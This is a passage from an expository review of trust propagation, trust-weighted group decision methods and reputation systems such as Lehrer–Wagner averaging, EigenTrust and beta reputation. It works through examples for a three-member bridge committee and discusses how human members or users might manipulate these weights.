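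Treating the values as probabilities shows how high the estimate could reasonably go. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that Ben's opinion of Dana is sound, in which case she is reliable with probability 0.7. If his opinion is worthless, the best guess is p, the share of newcomers who are reliable. Ana's estimate across both cases is 0.56 + 0.2p. The product assumes that p is zero, which is too pessimistic for most committees. With p at 0.5 the estimate is 0.66, and it exceeds Ben's 0.70 only if p is above 0.7. Even if every newcomer were reliable, the estimate would be 0.76, so no assumption about newcomers raises it to 0.90.

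In most of the other work, trust falls along a chain. Song and Barber describe trust as transferable with some reduction, and Wang and colleagues require the estimated trust to be lower than that of the weakest link. It is better to keep the level of trust separate from the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose Ben has seen Dana make ten cost estimates, seven good and three bad, and Ana's trust in Ben is 0.8. Hang and colleagues multiply both counts by 0.8, which gives Ana the equivalent of 5.6 good estimates and 2.4 bad ones. She still expects 70% of Dana's estimates to be good, but on the basis of eight observations instead of ten. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) keeps the total at ten and makes the result more uncertain with every link. Both methods avoid treating Ana's doubts about Ben as evidence against Dana.

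### One path or several

When several chains connect two members, Wu and colleagues (2016) use the shortest. In their example, three chains lead from the first expert to the third, and they choose the one with a single intermediary, combining the pairs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.3) into (0.95, 0.50). Wu and colleagues (2020) keep this rule and average the results if several chains tie for shortest. Using short chains makes sense with any operator, but it is nearly essential with the uninorm, because long chains of moderate trust all end up near 1.

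The 2015 model by Wu, Chiclana and Herrera-Viedma multiplies trust along each route and then combines the routes. In their example, the first of five experts has no stated trust in the fourth, but there are two ways to get there:

- Through the third expert, the pairs are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2). The product is (0.64, 0.16), with a trust score of 0.48.
- Through the fifth and second experts, the pairs are (0.7, 0.1), (1.0, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). The product is (0.63, 0.21), with a trust score of 0.42.

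The more trusted route comes first, and its weight is the square root of its share of the total trust score, √(0.48 / 0.90) = 0.73. The other route gets the remaining 0.27, and the weighted average is (0.64, 0.17). Wu and colleagues use the square root to represent the word "most", and an analyst can replace it with another function. The square root gives the leading route much more weight than it would get in proportion to the trust scores, which would make the weights 0.53 and 0.47. The difference hardly changes the average here because the two routes give such similar results.

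Using every route can count the same evidence more than once. If Ben and Chloe know Dana only through the same former colleague, their opinions of her rest on the same evidence. Hang and colleagues give an example in which one witness has made 55 observations and another 20. Three routes lead to the first witness, and adding up every route gives the equivalent of 128 observations, although there are only 75. They therefore keep only the most trusted route to each witness and add up the evidence from different witnesses.

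A "rumor problem" arises when Alice trusts Charlie because Bob does, and Bob trusts Charlie because Alice does. An analyst can prevent this by calculating every estimate only from stated trust values, not from earlier estimates.

### Is an enemy's enemy a friend?

If Ana trusts Ben and Ben distrusts Dana, Ana should probably be wary of Dana. If Ana also distrusts Ben, it is less clear what she should do. *Personalized Search* (2015) lists three possibilities: Ana could trust Dana as her enemy's enemy, distrust her even more, or ignore Ben.

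Guha and colleagues explain why the first two can both make sense. If Ana distrusts Ben because his values are opposed to hers, his dislike of Dana counts in Dana's favour. If Ana thinks Ben has poor judgement, and even Ben thinks poorly of Dana's, then Dana's may be worse still. The first reading corresponds to multiplying negative numbers. But if Ana trusts Ben, Ben trusts Chloe and Chloe distrusts Ana, multiplying around the circle oddly makes Ana distrust herself. In *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) likewise note that modelling the spread of distrust in a logically consistent way has proved difficult.

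For questions of fact, ignoring Ben is the safest choice, since praise or criticism from a person with poor judgement gives little information. Hang and colleagues do this, which leaves Ana uncertain about Dana. Under the 2016 uninorm method, if Ana distrusts Ben completely, she also distrusts Dana completely, whatever Ben thinks of Dana. A member with a bad reputation could therefore ruin a stranger's standing by being the only link to her. Wu and colleagues limit the damage with a separate condition that trust passes along a link only if it exceeds distrust.

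### Guha's four forms of propagation, and a test

A chain is only one of the patterns from which an analyst can estimate trust. Guha and colleagues use four, and each could supply Ana's missing trust in Dana:

- **Direct propagation:** Ana trusts Ben, and Ben trusts Dana.
- **Co-citation:** Ana and Ben both trust Chloe, and Ben also trusts Dana. Since Ana and Ben agree about Chloe, they may agree about Dana.
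- **Transpose trust:** Dana trusts Ana, and Ana may come to return it.
- **Trust coupling:** Ana trusts Ben, and Ben and Dana trust some of the same people.

If B is the table of stated trust, with a row for each person who trusts and a column for each person they might trust, one step of propagation is

$$C=\alpha_1B+\alpha_2B^{T}B+\alpha_3B^{T}+\alpha_4BB^{T}$$

where Bᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and the α's say how much each pattern counts. Multiplying C by itself produces longer sequences of steps. Distrust can be left out, or spread in the same way as trust with a minus sign, or count for a single step, so that people ignore the opinions of anyone they distrust.

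The test data came from Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers based on readership, and it added the distrust option about six months after launch, partly because people were manipulating the payment system. The network had 131,829 users and 841,372 statements, 85% of which expressed trust. Guha and colleagues hid one statement at a time and predicted it from the rest. They did this for 3,250 statements, using 81 combinations of settings.

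The best combination was wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with 15% for always guessing "trust". On a balanced set of 996 statements, half trust and half distrust, the lowest error was 14.7%, compared with 50% for always guessing "trust". The best settings gave direct propagation and co-citation a weight of 0.4 each and the other two patterns 0.1 each, and let distrust count for one step.

Under the same settings, direct propagation alone (6.7% error) and co-citation (6.6%) did almost as well. The co-citation result surprised Guha and colleagues, because co-citation does not assume that trust passes along a chain. The treatment of distrust mattered more. Spreading distrust along chains with a minus sign raised the error to 36.5% in one combination, much worse than always guessing "trust".

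The last step, which turns a computed score into a yes or no, also affected the error. The most successful rule sorts everyone Ana has already rated by their computed scores and gives Dana the label most common around her place in the list. With one overall cut-off instead, the error of the winning combination would have been 9.6%.

This is good evidence that propagation can predict stated trust in a large online network, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a committee. Most of the hidden pairs were only two steps apart, so the test shows little about how well propagation works over long chains. The hidden statements also came from people who knew enough about each other to have a view, whereas the gaps in a committee are mostly between people who don't.

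These data also cannot settle the argument over the uninorm, because if every trust statement counts as 1, the product, the minimum and the uninorm all give 1 for a chain of trust. Comparing them requires graded ratings such as those in FilmTrust. Hang and colleagues ran a similar test on these ratings, hiding one link at a time and comparing the estimate with the stated value, but they tested their own operators. The 2016 paper supports the uninorm with an illustration in which someone choosing a dust coat consults five friends whose trust values are assumed. The 2015 and 2020 papers also demonstrate their methods on examples, so none of the three reports an error rate to compare with Guha's 6.4%.

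In a group of four or five, the analyst can often do without propagation. Ana can read some of Dana's past work or talk to her for half an hour. If Ana still has no opinion, leaving the gap may be more honest than filling it with 0.56 or 0.90.

### Filling in missing scores

Trust can also fill gaps in the scores for the alternatives. Earlier methods estimated a missing judgement from the member's own other answers, on the assumption that people are consistent. The 2015 model by Wu and colleagues uses the scores of other members instead, weighted by trust. If member i has not scored alternative a on criterion c, the estimate is

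$$\hat g_i(c,a)=\frac{\sum_h s_{ih}\,g_h(c,a)}{\sum_h s_{ih}}$$

where s is member i's trust score for member h, stated or propagated, and the sums include only members who did score a on c.

In their example, five experts rate four suppliers from 0 (extremely poor) to 6 (extremely good). The first expert gives the second supplier no rating for reusing materials. The other four rate it 6, 4, 5 and 5, and the first expert's trust in them gives their ratings weights of 0.25, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.27. The resulting estimate is 4.98, or "very good", compared with a plain average of 5.00. The same expert leaves out the supplier's environmental certification, where the estimate is 3.23 and the plain average 3.25. Weighting by trust barely changes either estimate because the expert trusts the other four about equally.

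The effect is larger when trust differs more. Suppose Ana leaves the safety of X blank, and her trust scores are 0.8 for Ben and 0.4 for Chloe. Ben scored it 0.6 and Chloe 1.0, so the estimate is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0) / 1.2 = 0.73, whereas Ana would have said 0.60. Her overall value for X rises from 0.40 to 0.47, and the group's consensus level on X rises from 0.67 to 0.71, although nobody has changed their mind. Filled-in scores are averages of other people's scores, so they tend to make a group look more united than it is. An analyst should therefore also measure consensus without them.

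Filling the gap also changes the weight of each member's judgement. If the group then takes a plain mean of the three safety scores, Ben's judgement makes up 56% of the result and Chloe's 44%, because two-thirds of Ana's share goes to Ben and the rest to Chloe. Leaving Ana out would have given them 50% each. Filling the gap this way is reasonable if Ana left the blank because she knows little about safety and is happy to rely on the other two. If she was waiting for the inspection report, the analyst should wait for it before filling the gap.

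Wang and colleagues fill gaps using the judgements of members who are both trusted and similar in their preferences, much as a shopping site recommends what similar customers bought. Similarity is a sensible guide to how much Ana would like the look of a bridge, but it is less useful for safety, where people who think alike may share the same mistake. If one of Ana's criterion weights is missing, the analyst should ask her for it, because even if Ben knows more about bridges, he doesn't know better than she does how much safety matters to her.

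## Turning mutual trust into weights

Once the table of trust is complete, the analyst reduces it to one weight per member. The simplest method is to add up the trust each member receives. A more elaborate method averages the members' judgements repeatedly, which gives extra influence to members who are trusted by other trusted members.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each divide one unit of trust among the three of them, and may keep part of it for themselves:

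| Who gives the trust | To Ana | To Ben | To Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### Counting the trust each member receives

In-degree centrality measures a person's standing in a network by the links that point to them. With W for the table above and trust in oneself left out, member j's weight is

$$d_j=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}W_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_{i\neq k}W_{ik}}$$

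Ana receives trust of 0.2 from Ben and 0.1 from Chloe, a total of 0.3. Chloe also receives 0.3, and Ben receives 0.6. Dividing each person's total by the sum of 1.2 gives weights of 0.25 for Ana, 0.50 for Ben and 0.25 for Chloe. With these weights, X scores 0.575 and Y scores 0.593, so the group chooses Y, whereas it chose X under the plain mean.

A fixed budget of one unit of trust per member gives everyone equal say in the weights. If members instead rate one another freely from 0 to 1, someone who gives two colleagues 0.9 each hands out 1.8 units, while a more cautious member who gives them 0.3 and 0.1 hands out 0.4. The first member then has 4.5 times as much say. Rescaling each member's ratings to sum to 1 fixes this, but the cautious member's ratings become 0.75 and 0.25, which hides how little she trusts either colleague.

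*A Social Network for Societal-Scale Decision-Making Systems* uses received trust to let some people decide for many. Those who don't take part pass their votes along paths of trust to those who do. In its illustration, one active member has 1.5 votes, her own plus two quarter-votes passed on by others, and another has 2.5. The resulting weighting is closer to proxy voting than to a judgement of expertise.

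### Averaging until everyone agrees

Counting treats trust from every member equally. The repeated averaging of DeGroot and of Lehrer and Wagner gives more weight to trust from influential members. In every round, each member takes an average using their own row of the table as the weights.

Ana starts with a value of 0.40 for X. Her first revision is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.48. The others revise in the same way:

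| Round | Ana on X | Ben on X | Chloe on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.560 | 0.730 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.578 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.619 |
| 6 | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.590 |
| Limit | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The gap between Ana and Chloe halves every round. If f is the column of starting values, the values after k rounds are Wᵏf, so the powers of W show how much each member's starting judgement counts. After two rounds, and in the limit, they are

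$$W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.43&0.39&0.18\\0.26&0.48&0.26\\0.18&0.39&0.43\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\infty=\begin{pmatrix}0.286&0.429&0.286\\0.286&0.429&0.286\\0.286&0.429&0.286\end{pmatrix}$$

All the rows of the limit are the same, so the members end up agreeing about one another's weights as well as about X. The analyst can find these weights without going through the rounds, by solving

$$w_j=\sum_i w_i\,W_{ij},\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

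A member's weight is the total trust they receive, with each person's trust multiplied by that person's own weight. With weights of 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, X scores 0.586 and Y scores 0.591, so Y wins again, but narrowly.

Y wins under both methods because both reduce Chloe's weight, and X's lead under the mean depended on her. X beats Y only if 0.33 times Chloe's weight exceeds 0.20 times Ana's plus 0.10 times Ben's. Chloe has a low weight because the others place little trust in her, and they may be wrong, so the result doesn't show that Y is the better bridge.

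### When the averaging settles

*Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees* (Martini, 2011) sets out Lehrer and Wagner's conditions for averaging to produce agreement. Each row of weights must add up to 1 and contain no negative numbers. A "chain of respect" must link every member to every other, so that each person gives weight to somebody, who gives weight to somebody else, until the chain has reached everyone. At least one member must also keep some weight for themselves.

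The last condition prevents judgements from cycling forever. If Ana and Chloe were the whole group and each gave the other full weight, they would swap judgements every round. Ana's judgement would alternate between 0.40 and 0.90, and the two would never agree.

A missing chain of trust can split the group. Martini gives an example with four members in two pairs, where nobody trusts anyone in the other pair. Each pair reaches its own agreement, with weights of 0.40 and 0.60 in one and 0.14 and 0.86 in the other, and the two results need not match.

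The chain of respect is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Suppose Ben trusts only himself, while Ana and Chloe still give him some of their trust. No chain leads from Ben to anyone else, yet the group converges because Ana and Chloe move towards his value until all three value X at 0.50. Agreement only requires one member who keeps some self-trust and whom everyone else trusts, directly or through others. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that the members have listened to each other.

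### Gaining weight by overstating self-trust

As Ben's stubbornness suggests, any member can gain weight by assigning more trust to themselves. Suppose Ana changes her row from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.075, 0.025). She still rates Ben three times as highly as Chloe, and nobody else changes anything. Under repeated averaging, Ana's weight rises from 0.286 to 0.615, while Ben's falls to 0.231 and Chloe's to 0.154. X's score drops to 0.500 and Y's rises to 0.595, so Ana has increased the lead of Y, the option she prefers, from 0.006 to 0.095.

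A member's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{q_i}{1-W_{ii}}$$

where q is the weight the member would have if nobody could express self-trust. Ana's self-trust of 0.6 makes the denominator 0.4, and raising it to 0.9 makes the denominator 0.1. That multiplies her standing by four before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. As her self-trust approaches 1, her weight does too.

Lehrer and Wagner knew that members might state weights to manipulate the decision, and they considered it unacceptable to treat such weights as a disinterested summary of information. But that rule is of little help to an analyst who can't tell which weights are dishonest.

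A more practical defence is to delete self-trust and rescale each row to add up to 1. Ana's row becomes (0, 0.75, 0.25) whether her self-trust was 0.6 or 0.9, and the weights go back to 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286. Weights based on adding up received trust need the same rescaling. Without it, giving the others less trust would reduce their totals and raise Ana's share of the overall total from 0.25 to 0.33.

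Deleting self-trust can break the last condition for convergence, so the analyst should solve the equation for the weights instead of running the rounds. Deleting it also discards useful information. If Chloe is the only one who has read the safety inspection, she has good reason to rely on her own view of safety, but the table can no longer record that.

### Allies, persuasion and exaggerated scores

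Members can still trade trust with each other. Suppose self-trust doesn't count, and Ana and Ben agree to give each other 0.9 and Chloe 0.1. Chloe's weight falls from 0.286 to 0.091. *Consensus Reaching and Strategic Manipulation in Group Decision Making With Trust Relationships* (2021) made this kind of manipulation a research subject. It uses trust to help a group reach consensus and also examines how members might misuse it. According to *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023), the 2021 paper discusses strategies in which cliques alter their trust relationships to get the ranking they want.

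Members may also try to change whom the others really trust. Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014) studied a model in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions and can make an effort to win others' trust. Such efforts can connect a divided society and create opinion leaders, but when one person wins another's trust, the person who now trusts them may also gain influence.

Suppose that, starting from the original table, Ben persuades Chloe to give him the 0.1 of trust that she gave Ana. His weight rises from 0.429 to 0.471. Chloe's also rises, from 0.286 to 0.294, because she now gives more trust to the person who trusts her most. Her extra weight is enough to put X ahead, 0.594 to 0.591, so Ben loses the decision despite his greater influence.

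Some of the proposed defences change how the group calculates weights. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* mentions one that combines minimum adjustment with maximum entropy. Entropy is highest when all weights are equal, so maximising it counteracts attempts to concentrate weight on a few people. Another approach models countermeasures to both individual manipulation, where an expert changes their own behaviour to gain weight, and group manipulation, where several experts force an outlier to accept a particular recommendation. Li and colleagues propose having a third party supervise the process.

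Trust scores alone can't show whether a clique is dishonest, because two members who sincerely admire each other will give each other the same scores as two who have made a deal. An outside supervisor has an advantage here because they can ask members for their reasons.

Even when the trust table is secure, members can still manipulate the scores. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) analyses members who misreport their opinions, and lose something by doing so, in a network with several layers of connections. If π is a member's official weight, their effective weight in equilibrium is proportional to π + K, where K is larger for members who have a lot of leverage and lose little by lying. Members always report an opinion on the same side of the group's result as their true opinion, but further from it.

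With weights of 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, Chloe would need only a small exaggeration to put X back in front, reporting 0.93 for it instead of 0.90. The paper also shows that easy manipulation does no damage if the people who can change the result hold typical opinions, because their exaggerations then cancel out, but Chloe's opinion of X is far from typical.

### Rating one another in the analytic hierarchy process

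Groups using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a multi-criteria method, most often combined their members' judgements with a geometric mean. Ramanathan and Ganesh found cases where this breaks the Pareto principle, under which a group should not choose B if every member prefers A to B. A weighted arithmetic mean of the members' overall results passed all their tests except independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it requires member weights, which are hard to obtain in large groups and in questionnaires on public policy.

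*Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) gives an example of the Pareto problem. Three people compare two alternatives on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two of them think the second alternative is twice as good, and the third thinks the first is 99 times as good. The geometric mean makes the first alternative 2.9 times as good. A different person is the outlier on the second criterion, and on the third all of them favour the second alternative by nine to one. Each person prefers the second alternative overall, but the first wins when their judgements are combined one criterion at a time.

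Forman and Peniwati attribute violations of the Pareto principle to the order of the steps, not to the geometric mean. If members first calculate their own overall results and the group then averages them, both the arithmetic and the geometric mean satisfy the principle. Forman and Peniwati think the principle matters when members act as individuals with their own values, but not when they give up their own preferences for the good of an organisation.

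Thomas Saaty, who devised AHP, suggested deriving the members' weights from a second hierarchy, with factors such as expertise, past performance and persuasive ability. Persuasive ability is a strange reason to give somebody more weight on a question of fact. If the members make the judgements in the second hierarchy, the group needs another set of weights to combine those judgements, and so on without end.

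Ramanathan and Ganesh stop the regress by using the same weights at both levels. Each member rates all the members, and the ratings form the columns of a table M. If the true weights are w, then combining the ratings with those weights should give w back:

$$w=Mw$$

This is the equation for repeated averaging with rows and columns swapped. Ana, Ben and Chloe would again get weights of 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, but the method doesn't assume that they revise their opinions over many rounds. It has the same weakness, because Ana can raise her weight to 0.615 by rating herself at 0.9.

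Forman and Peniwati object that the method uses the same weights for members' opinions of their colleagues as for their opinions of the alternatives, though the two sets of weights need not be the same. Someone who has managed engineers for twenty years may be an excellent judge of who can estimate the cost of a bridge but be unable to estimate it themselves. The method would either give that person too much say over the bridge or waste their knowledge of the engineers.

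### Similarity instead of stated respect

Regan, Colyvan and Markovchick-Nicholls applied the Lehrer–Wagner model to a conservation project in California in 2006, without asking members how much they trusted one another. The group had to choose criteria for selecting urban open spaces, such as "contributes to biodiversity" and "provides recreational opportunities and benefits", and agree on a weight for each. According to Martini, they left out stated respect because asking everyone to assess everyone else was too complicated, members might manipulate their answers, and putting numbers on respect could cause ill feeling in a group that was supposed to be reaching agreement.

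They used the closeness of members' answers instead. If pᵢ is the weight that member i would give a criterion, then i gives member k the share

$$W_{ik}=\frac{1-|p_i-p_k|}{\sum_{m}\left(1-|p_i-p_m|\right)}$$

Each member therefore gives the largest share to themselves, tied with anyone who agrees with them exactly, and smaller shares to people who disagree with them more. The repeated averaging then works as before.

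Suppose Ana and Ben would give safety a weight of 0.5 and Chloe would give it 0.8. Ana's closeness to the three members is 1, 1 and 0.7, so her row is (0.370, 0.370, 0.259). Chloe's is (0.292, 0.292, 0.417). Closeness is mutual, so each member's final weight is proportional to their total closeness to everyone, which is 2.7 for Ana and Ben and 2.4 for Chloe. Their weights are 0.346, 0.346 and 0.308, and the group's weight for safety is 0.592, only slightly below the plain mean of 0.600.

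The formula stops people from gaining weight by stating more self-trust, but it doesn't stop them from exaggerating their preferences. If Chloe enters 1.0 instead of 0.8, her member weight falls to 0.286, yet the group's weight for safety rises to 0.643. With the plain mean it would have risen to 0.667, so the formula only slightly reduces the effect of her exaggeration.

Deriving weights from the distance between members' opinions also changes what the weights represent, from respect to agreement. Lehrer and Wagner justified the averaging by saying that members respect each other's judgement, but Ana may well agree with someone whose judgement she doesn't respect. Martini therefore asks whether it is rational to derive weights from distance. For a question of fact, it is hard to see why it would be, since Ana would give the most weight to the people least able to correct her.

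### Does respect oblige anyone to average?

Lehrer defended the model by appealing to consistency. Members who enter a discussion give the others some weight, because giving them none would be dogmatic. Giving somebody weight means letting their estimate affect one's own, so each member should move to the weighted average. If they still disagree afterwards, they still respect each other, so the same reasoning applies. Lehrer concluded that experts who go on disagreeing must have failed to share all their information, become dogmatic or missed the mathematical implications of their weights.

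Martini and colleagues reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. Ana's refusal to average gives Ben a weight of zero only if respect is a weight in an average, and she hasn't agreed to that. They cite the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defends keeping one's own view when an equally competent person disagrees, unless there is independent evidence that the other person is right. Even if Ana averages once out of respect for Ben, she isn't obliged to do it again.

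They do think Lehrer identified a real tension, since it is odd to trust someone's judgement and ignore it. But this tension only supports moving towards the other person's judgement, which can be done in many ways.

The model needs to define what a weight of 0.3 means. Lehrer and Wagner described it as the share of a vote that one member grants another, but that gives Ana no way to choose the number. Success rates don't work as weights because the weights in a row must add up to 1. If Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time, they get 0.5 each. If an equally good third member joins, their weights drop to 0.33, although neither has become less reliable.

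Statistics can give the weights a meaning. In the earlier variance calculation, a member's ideal weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that inexact weights still beat the plain mean if a more accurate member never gets less weight than a less accurate one and the ratio between any two weights is no larger than the ideal ratio.

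With error variances of 1 for Ana and Ben and 0.25 for Chloe, Chloe's ideal weight is four times Ana's or Ben's. Any weights that treat Ana and Ben equally and give Chloe between one and four times as much as either will produce a more accurate estimate than the mean. The weights from mutual trust favour Ben instead, which raises the variance of the group's estimate from 0.25 under equal weights to 0.29. If Ben were the accurate one, they would reduce the variance to 0.21.

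The same paper offers a better use for self-assessment than free self-trust. Each member compares their own accuracy with that of an imaginary standard member whose errors have variance s², and claims the weight

$$c_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+(n-1)\sigma_i^2}$$

The group then rescales the claims to add up to 1. With s² = 1, Chloe claims 0.67 and the others claim 0.33 each. Rescaling gives weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and a variance of 0.19. Overrating the standard member does no harm. With s² = 0.25, Chloe's weight rises to 0.60 and the variance falls to 0.17, close to the lowest possible. But members who are overconfident about themselves usually make the result worse.

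Lehrer and Wagner also gave examples in which statistics determine the best weights. Martini and colleagues reply that the weights in these examples come directly from the statistics, so neither mutual respect nor repeated averaging is needed to find them.

Even with agreed weights, the group has to choose a kind of average, and the choice can decide the result. With equal weights, X beats Y by 0.60 to 0.59 under the arithmetic mean, but Y beats X by 0.59 to 0.56 under the geometric mean. Lehrer and Wagner offered a theorem to show that only the arithmetic mean has certain mathematical properties, but the geometric mean has attractive properties too. Martini and colleagues argue that no formal property can settle the choice until the weights are given a meaning.

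There is no reason to run further rounds, because they reuse the same evidence. It would also be more natural for Ana to change her weights as she sees how the others revise their judgements than to apply the same row of weights six times.

Lehrer and Wagner offer another interpretation, in which each multiplication by a table adds a different kind of knowledge. One table records who knows about bridges, the next records who is good at recognising those people, and so on. This makes sense for two levels. Ana gives Chloe only 0.10 directly, but if she uses the same row to weigh the others' opinions of Chloe, the share rises to 0.18, as the top row of W² shows. By the fifth or sixth level, however, hardly anyone could supply the numbers. People also get worse at judging one another at higher levels, so those levels should count for less, but the model does not reduce their influence.

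According to Martini, Wagner later came to see the model as an advanced way of aggregating opinions rather than an account of how people should revise them. If so, Ana has no duty to adopt 0.586 as her own view of X. The figure is a compromise for the group, and there is little reason left to claim that it should make every member happy.

### A better case for disagreements of value

Martini and colleagues are much more favourable to the model when members disagree about values, because a weight can then express how much one member wants to satisfy another, which is a direct reason to average. If Ana wants 30% of her preference to depend on Ben's, a weighted arithmetic average does that. Results in social choice theory also show that this average is the only one with certain widely accepted properties, though Martini and colleagues don't consider that conclusive.

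After repeated averaging, the final weights usually differ from the ones people stated. Martini and colleagues discuss the worry that a member who keeps most of the weight becomes a covert dictator. They accept this objection for questions of fact, but for values they give the same answer as for the friend who holds out for Thai food. They also give the example of a vegan whose friends let her choose the restaurant, whether they see her as having a strong preference or as unwilling to compromise.

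That answer works better at a restaurant than on a form, because the vegan's friends know her and can see what the choice means to her. When Ana enters 0.9 for herself, she more than doubles her weight without giving anything up or telling the others why. A group that uses the model for values should therefore leave out self-trust and let members explain their strong preferences in person.

If members need a decision but not a consensus, voting and bargaining are serious alternatives to the model. Martini and colleagues also discuss disagreements that mix facts with values, such as those in an academic hiring committee whose members may agree on the strongest and weakest candidates but differ over which research fields to support. They advise separating questions of fact from questions of value where possible. In the bridge example, that would mean using repeated averaging for the criterion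 weights, if the members want to agree on them, and combining the scores some other way.

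## Weights from reputation and past record

Instead of asking members whom they trust, a group can score them on how their earlier work turned out. A reputation score condenses that history into one number that the whole group can see. Most of the formulas come from online markets and file-sharing networks, where strangers deal with each other often and soon find out whether they got what they wanted. Committees seldom have such frequent dealings or quick feedback, and this matters more than the choice of formula.

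### Counting good and bad ratings

The simplest score is the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, describe eBay's version, which added up a trader's ratings over the last six months. This kind of score favours people with more ratings. Someone with 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones scores 60, the same as someone with 60 good ratings and no bad ones, while someone with three good ratings and no bad ones scores only 3.

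The share of good ratings has the opposite fault, since three out of three gives a perfect 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid both problems by treating ratings as evidence about an unknown probability that the next dealing will go well. Before anyone has rated a person, they assume that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After r good ratings and s bad ones, the probability has a beta distribution with a = r + 1 and b = s + 1, and its expected value is

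$$E=\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

Three good ratings out of three give 4/5 = 0.80, and 80 out of 100 give 81/102 = 0.794. Someone with no ratings gets 0.50.

The first two scores are almost equal, but one is based on three ratings and the other on 100. The standard deviation is 0.16 with three ratings and 0.04 with 100. The chance that the true probability is below 0.6 is 13% with three ratings and practically zero with 100. A group that picked the highest expected value would choose the person with three ratings. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score reverses the order, with 0.64 against 0.75, but also makes it harder for new people to get started.

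In this system, a partly satisfactory transaction can add 0.5 to each count, and large transactions can count for more, so that nobody builds a reputation on trivial ones. Ratings must be independent, or the group counts the same evidence twice. Jøsang and Ismail say that ratings express satisfaction and that no reputation is objective. A score of 0.80 therefore predicts how often people will be satisfied with Ben's work, which may differ from how often he is right.

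### Discounting old ratings

The beta model assumes that a person's probability of success never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. People do change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of every existing rating by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new one arrives. After n ratings, the count of good ones is

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\lambda^{\,n-i}$$

and the bad ones work the same way. Suppose Ben has five good ratings followed by five bad ones. With λ = 1 nothing fades, and his score is 0.50. With λ = 0.8 it is 0.33, and it would have been 0.67 if the bad ratings had come first.

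Forgetting also discards evidence. With λ = 0.8, even an unlimited record carries no more weight than five new ratings, so no member's score can rise above 0.86. Old ratings fade only when new ones arrive, so a member who has been inactive for ten years keeps a decade-old record at full weight. Discounting ratings by age fixes this. R2Trust, one of the systems that Ureña and colleagues review, does so by giving each period of time its own weight, with later periods counting at least as much as earlier ones.

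### Weighting raters by their own standing

Jøsang and Ismail also discount ratings according to the rater's reputation, because some raters are less reliable than others. Suppose Chloe has eight good ratings and no bad ones, and she gives Dana three good ratings. Under their formula, these three count as 1.85 good ratings, so Dana's score is 0.74 instead of 0.80. However many good ratings Chloe gives Dana, they never count for more than eight, which limits how much one friend can raise Dana's score.

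EigenTrust applies the same idea to everyone at once. Kamvar and colleagues designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users pass off fake or infected files as real ones. Each user i rates every download from user j as good or bad, and s is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. The method sets negative values to zero and divides by the rater's total:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(s_{ik},0)}$$

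A user's reputation t is then the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reputation of the user who gave it:

$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,c_{ij}$$

This equation is the same one that gave the final weights under repeated averaging, but it uses counted downloads instead of stated trust. As with stated trust, dividing by the total stops users from giving others unlimited scores but hides how good each source is. A user who sent ten fake files also gets the same zero as a stranger.

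EigenTrust also assumes that people who share good files give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues model an attack on this assumption in which some malicious users share only good files and use the reputation they earn to raise the scores of accomplices who share bad ones.

### Collusion among raters

Real fraudsters have used a similar trick. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

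EigenTrust's remedy is to reserve part of everyone's trust for users known to be trustworthy, such as the designers of the network:

$$t_j=(1-a)\sum_i t_i\,c_{ij}+a\,p_j$$

Here a is the reserved part (unrelated to the a of the beta distribution), and p divides it among the trusted users. Suppose Ana and Ben give good ratings only to each other, Dana gives them only to Chloe, and Chloe divides hers equally between Dana and Ana. Without the remedy, Ana and Ben end up with all the reputation, because it flows to them from Chloe and never flows back. If the analyst names Chloe as the only trusted user and sets a to 0.2, the pair's share falls to 59%. Setting a to 0.5 lowers it to 29%, but Chloe then has 57%.

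The pair would have got nothing if Chloe had not rated Ana well. The remedy therefore works very well against a clique of strangers but much less well against colleagues whom others respect. It also gives the analyst a lot of power in a small group. This is less of a problem in large networks, and in the simulations the trusted users had above-average reputations but rarely the highest. When malicious users acted individually and made up as much as 70% of the network, EigenTrust kept fake files to around 10% of downloads, and these were mostly fakes that honest users had shared by mistake.

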